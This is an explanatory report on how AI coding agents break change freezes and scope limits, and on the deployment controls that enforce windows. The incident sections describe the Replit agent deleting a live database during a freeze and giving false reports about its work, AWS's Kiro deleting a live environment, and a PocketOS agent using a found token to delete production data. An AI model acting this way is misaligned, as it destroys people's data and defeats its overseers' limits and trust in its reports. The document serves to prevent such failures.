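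Repeating the order in capital letters helps with only some of these conditions. It puts the instruction back into the context and shows that the freeze is still on, but it gives the agent no indication that the table it is working on holds records of 1,206 real people.

An agent told to observe a freeze has to know whether the freeze is still on, but a language model has no clock of its own. It can work out the time from a timestamp in its context or by calling a tool that returns the time. Otherwise, a message sent on Friday evening and one sent on Monday morning just follow each other in the transcript. Suppose the bookseller from the earlier example tells an agent on Saturday, "No changes until Tuesday." If the next message arrives on Monday and says, "Customers can't see their orders, please sort it out," the agent has to know that it is Monday to recognize that the freeze still applies.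 It could also make the opposite mistake and still refuse repairs on Wednesday.

An agent doesn't need to check the time to follow a freeze with no end date, but it must decide what counts as lifting the freeze. Fortune and SaaStr mention no end date for Lemkin's freeze. He kept talking to the agent during the freeze, and Replit had no mode at the time that let a user ask a question without risking that the agent would change something in response. The agent could have interpreted any request for help with a fault as permission to fix it. An explicit phrase for ending the freeze would have reduced this ambiguity, provided the agent retained the phrase.

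An agent may have the freeze instruction, understand it and know that it applies, and still run a command because it ranks finishing the task above the freeze. Lemkin had asked the agent for a working program and for no changes without his approval, and these aims conflicted whenever something broke. Developers train coding agents largely to finish what users ask for, and a missing table or a failing test stands in the way of that. The violation on 20 July looks like this kind of failure, because Lemkin had been complaining about broken freezes for two days, though a fresh session without the old messages would explain it just as well.

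We cannot estimate $p_1$ to $p_4$ from Lemkin's case. It is one project, and it became news because the freeze failed. Users whose agents obeyed a freeze had no reason to post about it. The case does show that the product of the four was below one on a system where a single failure was enough to delete everything.

### The agent's explanation

Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, replying that it had seen empty results from the database, had "panicked", and had run commands without permission. SaaStr repeats this as the cause of the deletion, with "panicked" in quotation marks, and many news reports opened with it.

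The reply is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. The model wrote it afterwards, in response to an angry question that already mentioned the deletion, the freeze and the missing permission. Its context may also have included the earlier commands and their results, but it would not have included a record of the internal computation that led to the deletion. "I panicked" is what a person would plausibly write after such an accident, and language models learn to write from large amounts of human-written text.

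The agent's record over the same few days is another reason for doubt. It had produced false reports about its own work and had just given a confident, wrong answer about the rollback. Lemkin also had it write an apology and score the severity of its conduct out of 100, but neither exercise gave it new information about what had happened.

Parts of the explanation can be checked against a database log, which could show whether the queries returned nothing, which command followed and how many seconds later. If the tables were already empty before the destructive command, something else had removed the records and the explanation would need revising. To find out whether the freeze was missing, misunderstood or outranked, Replit would need the exact context from before the command. Engineers could then run the model on that context many times against a copy of the database, rewording the freeze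 in some runs and clearly labelling the database as live in others. If the deletions stopped when they added the label, the agent had probably not recognised that the database was live.

The same caution applies to other agents' confessions. In 2026, an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, another software company. The founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent could list the safety rules it had broken. This shows that the agent could state the rules when asked, but not whether they had any influence on the command.

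### What Replit changed

Replit's main remedy was to give each program two databases, one for development and one for live customer data. Its announcement, reproduced by PulseAugur, confirms that a single database had previously served both. Masad promised the separation on 20 July, and heise online reported soon afterwards that it was in beta testing and would reach all users within weeks.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now create and alter tables in the development database. It can access production only through a read replica, a copy that it can query but not change. A mistaken command therefore reaches test data or fails. Protecting production data from direct commands no longer depends on whether the agent recognises a live database, remembers a freeze, knows the date or follows the rule.

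Since February 2026, Replit's agent has also been able to read the logs of published programs, so that it can look for faults in live use. An agent that could investigate production but had to leave repairs to someone else would not have deleted SaaStr's records, though it would be less convenient than one that does both.

The separation between the development and production databases has limits that matter during a freeze. When a user publishes a new version, Replit updates the production database to match any structural changes the agent made in development, such as added or deleted columns. It flags changes that could remove data, can test them on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent has renamed a table and the user does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit deletes the table's data. This protection therefore depends on the user reviewing the changes carefully,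 possibly while rushing to meet a launch date.

The protection also covers only production databases that Replit manages. A user can connect a program to an outside database by storing its credentials in the project, and that database enforces whatever permissions the credentials carry. Older projects also had to be moved, and some copies of programs kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. The documentation still explains how to check whether a published program shares its database with development.

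Even a complete separation isn't a freeze, because the agent can still rewrite the program's code at any time, and Lemkin had wanted the code left alone too.

The planning-only mode that Masad promised comes closer to that. Replit (2025) introduced it as Plan mode in a changelog of 5 September. In this mode, the agent discusses work and draws up a list of tasks. According to Replit's *Plan mode*, users can ask questions without modifying the project's code or data, and building starts only after they approve a plan. The freeze is set by a switch on the screen instead of being held in the agent's memory, so it isn't lost in a summary and the agent doesn't have to guess whether it has ended. Plan mode also removes many of the occasions counted by $n$, because users can ask about a fault without prompting the agent to repair it.

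How much this helps depends on what the switch does. If it removes the agent's write tools, the agent cannot make a change, however badly it misreads the situation. If it only adds a sentence to the context telling the agent to plan, it is still an instruction like Lemkin's, though better placed. Replit's page describes how the mode behaves but not how the platform enforces it.

Another page of Replit's documentation describes planning "without a separate mode", in which the user asks for a plan in plain language and must tell Replit explicitly if it should not go on to build. This approach again relies on an instruction, so it depends on all four conditions holding.

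SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, and the objection is sound. The person who starts the mode can leave it with one click, and so can a colleague who doesn't know about the freeze. The agent's background work waits for review by default, but users can choose to have it applied automatically. A team-wide freeze needs a rule that stays in force after any one person's chat session ends.

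Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation and added a one-click way to restore a project. These changes address the false answer about the rollback and make recovery faster, but they would not have prevented the deletion.

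## AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS: agents with more production access than intended

Lemkin had declared a freeze before Replit's agent deleted his database. In two later cases, an agent damaged a live system with no reported freeze in force. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, went down in China after engineers let a coding agent change it. In April 2026, an agent doing routine work on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database. Both agents had permissions that nobody had meant to give them. The reports describe breaches of approval or scope, so a check of the date and time would probably have let both changes through.

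### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times broke the AWS story on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. In mid-December, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, to change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

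Deleting and recreating an environment is often a reasonable repair. Engineers regularly do it with test systems, because a fresh copy has none of the faults that built up in the old one. Doing it to a live service, though, leaves customers without that service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Standard, an AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by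 Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) also quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

The Financial Times account is true only if Kiro chose to delete the environment, the engineers let it go ahead without anyone else's approval, and the deletion caused the interruption. Amazon rejected the newspaper's conclusion, but did not specifically deny in its statement that Kiro chose the deletion or that nobody else approved it.

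Amazon's explanation is true only if the engineer's role allowed more than AWS intended and a correctly configured role could have blocked the change. Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI" also requires that an engineer working by hand with the same role would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon said a manual action could have caused the same problem, but this shows only that a manual deletion was possible. The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

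Both accounts are compatible with an agent that inherits its operator's permissions. In the notation of Bilal and colleagues, the misconfigured role made $\mathcal{A}_k$, the set of available actions, too large, and Kiro then chose a harmful action from that set. The probability of the deletion is

$$P(\text{deletion}) = P(\text{chosen}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{chosen}).$$

The Financial Times sources described the agent's choice to delete the environment, and Amazon described the permission that allowed it. The outage would not have happened without both. An engineer may hold a dangerous permission for years without harm because she never thinks of deleting a whole environment to fix a small fault, but an agent with the same permission may consider that option on its first day.

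It matters more whether anyone approved the deletion in Kiro itself, which is unclear from Amazon's statements. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either the engineer agreed to the deletion when asked, or the engineer had configured Kiro to proceed without asking. "User error" describes the first possibility well. In the second, the human mistake came earlier, and Kiro selected the deletion on its own. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which makes the second more likely. Even if the engineer approved the request, that would not have been a second person's review, because Kiro was asking the same engineer who had given it the job.

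### The disputed second event

Several Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about another recent outage, which involved a different AI coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. The senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

The Decoder reported that Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal tool or in another part of Amazon. AWS also told The Decoder that it had added safeguards "following these events". The plural suggests more than one incident, but it may just be loose wording. There is good evidence that some Amazon employees believed a second incident had occurred, but only weak evidence that customers lost an AWS service because of it.

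After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder argues that the timing of these measures "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. That seems too strong, because a company that blamed access controls would naturally tighten them. But the peer review requirement suggests that one engineer could previously reach at least some production systems without a colleague's review.

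A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents for an Amazon operations meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that CNBC found someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. It had told Fortune (2026) for an earlier article that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

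Amazon was encouraging its staff to use Kiro, and management had set a goal of 80 percent using it every week, according to Engadget. If agents keep inheriting their operators' permissions, each new user adds another chance for an agent to find a permission that AWS configured too broadly, even if Kiro makes no more mistakes per task than an engineer.

### A precedent from 2012

Excessive access caused an AWS outage on 24 December 2012, long before AWS had coding agents. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) explains that a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process against the live records of Elastic Load Balancing. The process deleted part of the data that AWS used to manage customers' load balancers, and the developer did not notice.

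The load balancers kept working at first because they did not need the deleted records for ordinary traffic. For a couple of hours, engineers could not work out why customers could create new load balancers but not manage existing ones. Load balancers began to fail only when AWS's automation tried to resize or reconfigure them from incomplete records. The team switched off that automation at 5:02 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the deletion. At the peak, the fault affected 6.8% of running load balancers. AWS declared the service normal at 12:05 p.m. on Christmas Day.

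AWS normally blocked access to production data unless it was approved each time. It had made an exception for a few developers who were running operational procedures by hand until AWS finished automating them. Their access should still have needed approval each time, but someone had made it permanent. AWS concluded that the usual approval would have prevented the deletion.

That conclusion is convincing because the developer had not meant to touch production. A person who thinks she is cleaning up test data would not request access to live data, so the process would have failed with a permission error. But requiring approval does less to stop someone who intends the change and believes it is right. In the Cost Explorer case, the engineers intended Kiro to change the system, and they would probably have requested access for it.

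AWS also wrote in 2012 that it used this protection across all its services. Yet by Amazon's own account, a role at Cost Explorer was too broad thirteen years later. A company with a sound access policy can still miss a role that doesn't follow it. Both outages came in December, when many companies restrict changes, but AWS's 2012 report doesn't mention a holiday freeze either.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

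Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a long account on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. His company used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, events went as follows:

1. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.
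2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on someone's account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the volume.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the backups stored with it.

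The deletion took nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation or warn that the volume held live data. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains. He wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete volumes.

Crane had approved work in staging but not in production, so the deletion was outside the agent's scope at any hour. The agent later wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this is weak evidence of what led to the command, but it is consistent with a mistake about which system the volume belonged to.

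Crane also stressed that his project had explicit safety rules. The rule the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule did not name the action that destroyed the database, which was deleting a disk at a hosting company. Most engineers would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a database. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent calls must enforce the rules.

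He also cited a failure of Cursor's planning mode in December 2025. After a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee called this a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

### How much data PocketOS recovered

News reports disagree about the outcome, mainly because many relied on Crane's first post. He wrote it more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS had restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

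Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says more cautiously that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". Two earlier reports are therefore out of date. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that the data from recent months could not be fully recovered.

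Full recovery is the best-supported conclusion. Railway had an obvious interest in claiming it, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers only a day earlier, did not.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when they made contact about two days after the deletion. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quoted a reply from him, so it is unclear why the recovery did not start sooner.

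Railway said that it had restored the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps offsite in case a data centre fails. But in the support thread *Deleted databse in Hobby plan*, its support staff had told another customer that deleting a volume removed its backups and that the company kept no infrastructure-level snapshots for recovering deleted resources. Perhaps the disaster backups did not cover that customer, or the support staff did not know about them. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and it is unclear whether a less visible customer would have got the data back.

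### Access for one change at a time

Standing access is convenient because an engineer can repair a fault at 3 a.m. without waking a colleague for approval. But any program that runs with her credentials can also change the system at any hour without approval.

The alternative is to grant access for each change. An engineer or agent requests access to a named system for a stated job, and another person approves the request. The requester then receives a credential that works only for that job and expires soon afterwards.

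Suppose a developer needs to work on production for half an hour twice a month. Standing access exposes the system to her mistakes for all 8,760 hours of the year, while access granted only for each change exposes it for 12. With access per change, a process she mistakenly started on production at a random time would fail more than 99.8% of the time. Real mistakes are less random, because people confuse test and production most easily when they are working on both.

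In the 2012 outage, granting access separately for each change would have stopped the maintenance process before it deleted any records. At PocketOS, the agent could still have searched the whole machine and found the token, but the token would no longer have worked, provided it had expired when the work on web domains ended.

Whether a second person's approval would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage depends on what that person approved. If a colleague had approved "let Kiro fix the Cost Explorer environment" and the system had then issued the same broad role, Kiro could still have deleted the environment. A role limited to editing a few settings would have blocked the deletion. A colleague who reviewed the deletion command just before it ran could also have stopped it.

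AWS described its new safeguard as peer review for production access. Such review works best when the person requesting access already knows what they will do with it. An agent may decide what to do only after it has access, so the reviewer can assess its action beforehand only if the permission is narrow.

Granting access separately for each change also slows urgent repairs, particularly when the only other person who can approve them is asleep. Teams usually need an emergency procedure, which an agent should not be able to use on its own.

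### Limits on what a token can do

Crane wrote that Railway did not limit its tokens by environment or by operation and that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab disagreed in part and listed four types of access:

- An account token works on everything the user can reach.
- A workspace token works on a single workspace, such as a team's.
- A project token works on one project, and its owner can limit it to one environment.
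- OAuth lets an outside application act with permissions that the user has explicitly granted.

The token at PocketOS had account-wide access. Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed.

Abdelwahab's list addresses Crane's complaint about environments but leaves much of the complaint about operations unaddressed. The first three types limit where a token works, but he describes no limit on what it can do there. PocketOS presumably needed its token to manage domains in production, so a token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion but been useless for that job. A token limited to production could have managed the domains, but it could also have deleted the production database. To allow the domain work and still block the agent's command, the token had to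 be limited to changing domains.

Limiting access by environment would have been the better protection against the 2012 outage. The developer's process was presumably meant to delete records somewhere, so a credential that could delete only test records would have allowed the intended work and blocked the accident. For Cost Explorer, a role without permission to delete environments would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment. Kiro might then have tried to repair it piece by piece, which could also have gone wrong, though probably on a smaller scale.

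Railway recommends that agents connect through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to other software. The server offers agents a fixed list of tools, the user chooses which projects they can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. However, the agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file and called Railway's API directly, and an agent with access to the MCP server could do the same if such a token were still on the machine. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is therefore an overstatement.

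After the incident, Cooper also promoted a Railway product called Guardrails as timely. It lets an administrator disable certain actions for other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote about it, it could restrict the creation of public web domains and public network connections. Neither restriction would have stopped the agent from deleting a volume.

### Delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented PocketOS's loss, but it worked only in the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. When someone deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but it erased the data immediately if a program sent the same request through the API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), Railway's staff had explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

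The difference protected people from mistakes, but not programs. That may have made sense when the programs were mostly deployment scripts that engineers had written and tested, but it made much less sense once agents began to write their own commands.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Railway would now accept the agent's command, but the deletion would take effect two days later unless Crane cancelled it. If the database went offline while the deletion was pending, his customers would still have an outage, but he could end it without waiting for Railway to find a backup.

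To delay deletions this way, the platform has to keep track of every pending one even if one of its own servers fails. Abdelwahab explained in another article that Railway uses Temporal, a system for running long processes, which keeps a complete history of each process so that it can pause or recover it.

A delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In the later support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's API returned success but the volumes stayed in the list. Railway replied that the volumes were still in the 48-hour delay and that it had emailed a link for cancelling the deletion. Meirelon had assumed that the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could easily make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful way to delete the data. The API should return a pending status and the time when the deletion becomes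 permanent.

Delayed deletion might have shortened the Cost Explorer outage by letting engineers switch the old environment back on. The published accounts do not give the share of the 13 hours spent rebuilding it, so the time saved is hard to estimate. In 2012, AWS noticed within hours that records were missing, so a two-day delay would have left plenty of time to restore them.

### Separate backups

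Crane quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that the backups were stored in the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab explained it somewhat differently, saying that the old API command had also deleted the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On either explanation, one command left PocketOS unable to access its database or the backups.

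A backup should therefore be stored somewhere else, so that a failed disk or a fire does not destroy both copies. It should also require different credentials to delete, so that a single token cannot erase both. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. A company that wants more protection can keep another copy with a different provider and keep that provider's credentials off any machine where an agent works.

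Separate backups would have let Crane restore recent bookings himself, though they would not have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's database. They would have helped little in the Cost Explorer incident, where no report mentions lost data.

The 2012 outage shows that restoring a backup can take a long time even when a suitable one exists. AWS's first method took several hours and failed to produce a usable copy. The team succeeded with another method at 2:45 a.m., more than 14 hours after the deletion, and then spent nearly three more hours merging in the changes made since.

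PocketOS faced a similar problem after restoring its three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from its database, but Stripe, its payment processor, was still billing them. Crane expected to need weeks to reconcile the database with Stripe's records. Railway's recovery presumably made that easier, but PocketOS would still have had to combine the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend.

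## How deployment systems enforce windows and freezes

Lemkin could only type his freeze into a chat. Most larger organisations keep their windows and freezes in a calendar that software can read, but how much this helps depends on which program reads it and what that program can block. Four widely used controls are Change Calendar in AWS Systems Manager, sync windows in Argo CD, deploy freezes in GitLab, and maintenance windows and exclusions in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). All four apply fixed rules without using a language model.

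### AWS Change Calendar

Systems Manager is a set of AWS tools for running large numbers of servers. AWS's *Amazon Systems Manager Change Calendar* describes two types of calendar. One is open by default and closes during events, which suits a freeze. The other is closed by default and opens during events, so each event is a maintenance window. An administrator can switch a calendar's type, but AWS's *Updating a change calendar* warns that this reverses the effect of every event. Switching a calendar that is open by default could therefore allow changes during a planned freeze.

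Reading a calendar's state and editing the calendar require different permissions, so an agent can be allowed to read the state without being able to edit the calendar. An agent that can edit the calendar can open it for its own changes.

An AWS change calendar doesn't block changes itself, so a program has to check the calendar's state. AWS's *GetCalendarState* returns either OPEN or CLOSED, and the time when the state will next change. A program can check several calendars at once, and gets OPEN only if all of them are open, so a team can check its own window and a company-wide freeze in one request.

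AWS offers two ways to enforce a change calendar in Automation, the Systems Manager tool that runs "runbooks", or procedures that a machine carries out step by step. One way, described in AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks*, is to add a step that lets the runbook continue only if the calendar is open. This step protects only that runbook and checks the calendar once.

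The stronger method dates from January 2023, when AWS (2023) announced that Automation could check the calendar. An administrator must first tick a box, after which Automation refuses to run any runbook in the account while the calendar is closed. According to AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation*, runbooks have no date or time limits by default. The instructions include no override for a single urgent run, so someone would have to edit the calendar or untick the box, which lifts the limit for every runbook in the account. They also don't cover runbooks still running when the calendar closes.

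### Argo CD sync windows

Argo CD is a reconciliation loop that "syncs" programs running on Kubernetes with files in a code repository. Argo CD's *Sync Windows* lets a team define periods that either allow or deny syncs. Each has a start time, a duration and a list of the applications, clusters or namespaces (subdivisions of a cluster) that it covers. The rules are:

- If no window matches an application, Argo CD allows every sync.
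- If an allow window matches, Argo CD syncs the application only while such a window is open.
- An active deny window overrides any allow window.

Under the first rule, a mistake in a name pattern can leave an application out of a freeze. A deny window for applications named "order-*" does not match "bookshop-orders", so Argo CD will keep deploying that application throughout the freeze.

Windows in Argo CD belong to a project, so anyone who can edit the project can set them. Argo CD itself refuses syncs that a window prohibits, so no pipeline has to check the window first. Each window can include an exception for manual syncs, so that it blocks the syncs Argo CD starts automatically but allows those that someone requests. A sync that an operations agent starts with Argo CD's sync command would presumably count as manual, so a team that turns on this exception for its engineers probably turns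 it on for its agents too.

When a window closes, Argo CD blocks a sync that is still running unless the team has enabled sync overrun, which lets automatic syncs finish if the rules allowed them when they started. If several windows apply, one window without the option can stop the sync. The option seems recent, since the documentation for version 3.2.1 shows much the same example configuration without it.

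### GitLab deploy freezes

GitLab stores code and runs pipelines, which are sequences of automatic jobs that build, test and deploy a program. A project's Maintainer or Owner, the two most senior roles, sets the start and end of a freeze. According to GitLab's *Releases*, GitLab gives each job a variable named CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE during the freeze, and the deployment job has to test for the variable and stop itself. GitLab supplies a template that does this in a few lines, but a job without the test deploys as usual. The statement in GitLab's *Deployment safety* that "no deployment can be executed" during a freeze is therefore true only of jobs that contain the test.

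GitLab sets freezes one project at a time, although GitLab (2024) acknowledges that organisations may want to freeze a whole group of projects. A company with 200 projects must set 200 freezes, by hand or with a script, and make sure that all 200 pipelines include the freeze test.

When a system checks for a freeze also matters. In GitLab's *Dynamically apply deploy freezes to existing pipelines*, a user describes a team that leaves long testing periods between environments. If GitLab created the pipeline before the freeze, an engineer could still promote the release to production by hand during the freeze, apparently because GitLab had evaluated the job's rules when it created the pipeline. This is an example of stale authority. GitLab's current template contains both a rule and a shell command that tests the freeze variable when the job starts. The shell command should catch the late promotion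 if GitLab sets the variable afresh for each job, as its description of the variable suggests. A team that copies only the rule would lose that protection.

The template has no emergency exception. Even a job that an engineer starts by hand fails during the freeze, so an urgent fix requires a Maintainer to shorten the freeze or someone to edit the pipeline. A deployment already under way when the freeze begins continues, because the job checks for a freeze only once, before deploying.

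GitLab distinguishes two reasons to stop deploying its own services. *Production Change Lock*, from the documentation for the Runway deployment platform, describes a lock that covers whole departments during events such as major holidays. A separate freeze covers one service, for example "to stop automation from overwriting a manual rollback". Puppet caused a similar problem at Reddit when it undid the pause.

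### GKE maintenance windows and exclusions

GKE runs Kubernetes clusters for Google's customers and upgrades them automatically. Google Cloud's *Maintenance windows and exclusions* explains how a cluster's administrator can set one recurring window for this work and add freezes, called exclusions. GKE checks these settings itself before upgrading, so enforcement doesn't depend on a check in a separate pipeline. If work runs past the end of the window, GKE tries to pause it and resume in the next one.

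These settings mainly restrict Google's automation and leave the customer's own actions much freer. An administrator or agent who requests an upgrade during a freeze gets it at once. Google Cloud's *Manage cluster lifecycle changes to minimize disruption* lists which other changes wait and which don't, which is hard to guess. After a change to network policies, GKE waits for the maintenance window before it rebuilds the nodes, the machines that run the customer's programs. After a change to the labels on a group of nodes, GKE rebuilds every node in the group immediately, even during a freeze. An agent that edits a label during a freeze, assuming it is only a note on a machine, could restart half of a shop's programs.

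Google may also override a freeze to patch a critical security hole, and most repairs to the control plane, the part of the cluster that manages the rest, go ahead regardless of the settings. A complete freeze on upgrades can last at most 90 days, and the administrator must leave at least 48 hours open for maintenance in any 92-day period. Exclusions don't repeat, so someone has to enter a December freeze again each year.

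### Where the check sits

The table adds Lemkin's freeze for comparison and splits Change Calendar by its two methods.

| Control | Where the check sits | What can still change the system | Work running when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze typed into a chat | The agent's instructions | Any command its credentials allow | Depends on the agent |
| GitLab deploy freeze | The pipeline | Jobs without the test, and anything outside the pipeline | Continues |
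| Change Calendar, as a step in a runbook | The pipeline (here, the runbook) | Other runbooks and direct calls to AWS | Continues after passing the step |
| Change Calendar, account-wide | The service that runs the runbooks | Direct calls to AWS | AWS gives no rule |
| Argo CD sync window | The service that performs the sync | Manual syncs, if allowed, and direct edits to the cluster | Argo CD blocks it, unless overrun is on |
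| GKE window or exclusion | The service that performs the upgrade | Manual upgrades, some manual edits, repairs, urgent patches | GKE tries to pause it |

A pipeline check covers only the changes that go through the pipeline. Suppose the bookseller has set a GitLab freeze correctly and every deployment job contains the test. An agent investigating slow orders uses a key to the company's AWS account to request a database restart. AWS verifies the key and its permissions, then restarts the database. No GitLab job runs, so nothing tests the freeze variable. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it found a token and called Railway's API.

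Moving the check into a service narrows this gap but doesn't necessarily close it. The account-wide setting in AWS applies only to runbooks, so it doesn't block a direct request to restart a server. Argo CD refuses syncs, but an agent with credentials for the cluster can edit the cluster directly through Kubernetes. The freeze may even make such an edit last longer. An Argo CD installation that corrects differences automatically would normally soon undo the edit, but a deny window blocks that correction until the freeze ends.

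The remedy is to remove the agent's direct write access. The bookseller could let the agent start one named runbook and give only the runbook permission to restart the database. If Automation blocks the runbook, the agent has no other way to make the change. Engineers can test this by declaring a freeze on a copy of the system and using the agent's own credentials to try a harmless change by every route they can think of. This setup limits the agent to repairs for which somebody has already written a runbook.

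### A thirty-minute migration at 03:50

Even a correctly placed check at the start can let a change run outside its window. Suppose the bookseller approves another migration of its orders database, to run between 02:00 and 04:00. The migration takes 30 minutes. An earlier job delays the agent until 03:50, when it checks the calendar, finds the window open and begins. Without further checks, it will finish at 04:20.

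**Stopping at 04:00** interrupts the migration a third of the way through. This does little harm if the agent has only been copying records to a new table that the shop doesn't use yet. If it has been rewriting the live table, some orders are in the old layout and some in the new, and the agent has to reverse its work. Reversing ten minutes of changes might take another ten, so the agent would still be altering the database at 04:10.

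An attempt to stop a task may also fail. In October 2021, AWS gave its separate scheduling tool, Maintenance Windows, a choice between letting tasks continue and cancelling them at a cutoff time (AWS, 2021). AWS's *cutoffBehavior* explains that cancelling sends a stop request to a running command but does not guarantee that the process will end. The task's status becomes TIMED_OUT whether or not it does. An agent that read this status as "stopped" and retried a migration could have two migrations running on the same table.

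**Finishing late** at 04:20 is often safer for the data, because a completed migration leaves the database in an intended state. Perhaps for this reason, AWS's scheduling tool lets running tasks continue by default. But the last 20 minutes are outside the window unless someone with authority extends it, and the window may have closed at 04:00 because the nightly backup starts then. If every job is allowed to overrun, the closing time only limits when work can start.

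**Refusing to start** avoids the choice. Let $t$ be the present time, $d$ the expected duration, $r$ the time a rollback would need and $t_{\text{close}}$ the end of the window. The agent starts only if

$$t + d + r \le t_{\text{close}}.$$

A migration started at 03:50 could run until 04:40 if it needs a 20-minute rollback. The window closes at 04:00, so the agent does not start it. The latest acceptable start is 03:10. If the migration is still running at 03:40, the agent must stop it and begin the rollback to finish by 04:00.

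$d$ should come from a slow run instead of an average one. If one rehearsal in ten took 45 minutes, using that figure moves the latest start to 02:55. The agent can then start only in the first 55 of the window's 120 minutes, and some nights it won't start in time. For planned work this is usually the best of the three policies, since missing a window normally just delays the work until the next one.

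AWS provides most of what an agent needs to apply the rule. It returns the calendar's current state along with the time when that state will next change, which shows when an open window will close. AWS's sample reply omits that time, so the agent's code should not start the work if the field is missing. Checking whether the calendar is open at 03:50 and at 04:40 would be a poor substitute, because it could close and reopen in between.

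AWS's scheduling tool applies a cruder version of the rule. According to AWS Fundamentals' *AWS::SSM::MaintenanceWindow*, the tool starts no new tasks after a cutoff, which is set as a number of hours before the window ends. A one-hour cutoff would have prevented anything from starting after 03:00. Teams that also use the cancel option might not expect AWS to send the stop request at the cutoff rather than at the end of the window. A command that started at 02:45 would get the request at 03:00, with an hour of the window left.

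GKE can pause an upgrade partway because a cluster can run with some nodes on an older version than others. The bookseller could design its migration similarly, in ten batches of three minutes that each leave the database usable. Starting at 03:50, the agent would finish three batches by 03:59 and leave the other seven for the next window. A check before each batch would also catch an approval withdrawn in the meantime. Such a migration takes more work to write, and some database changes can't be divided.

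### Time zones and clock changes

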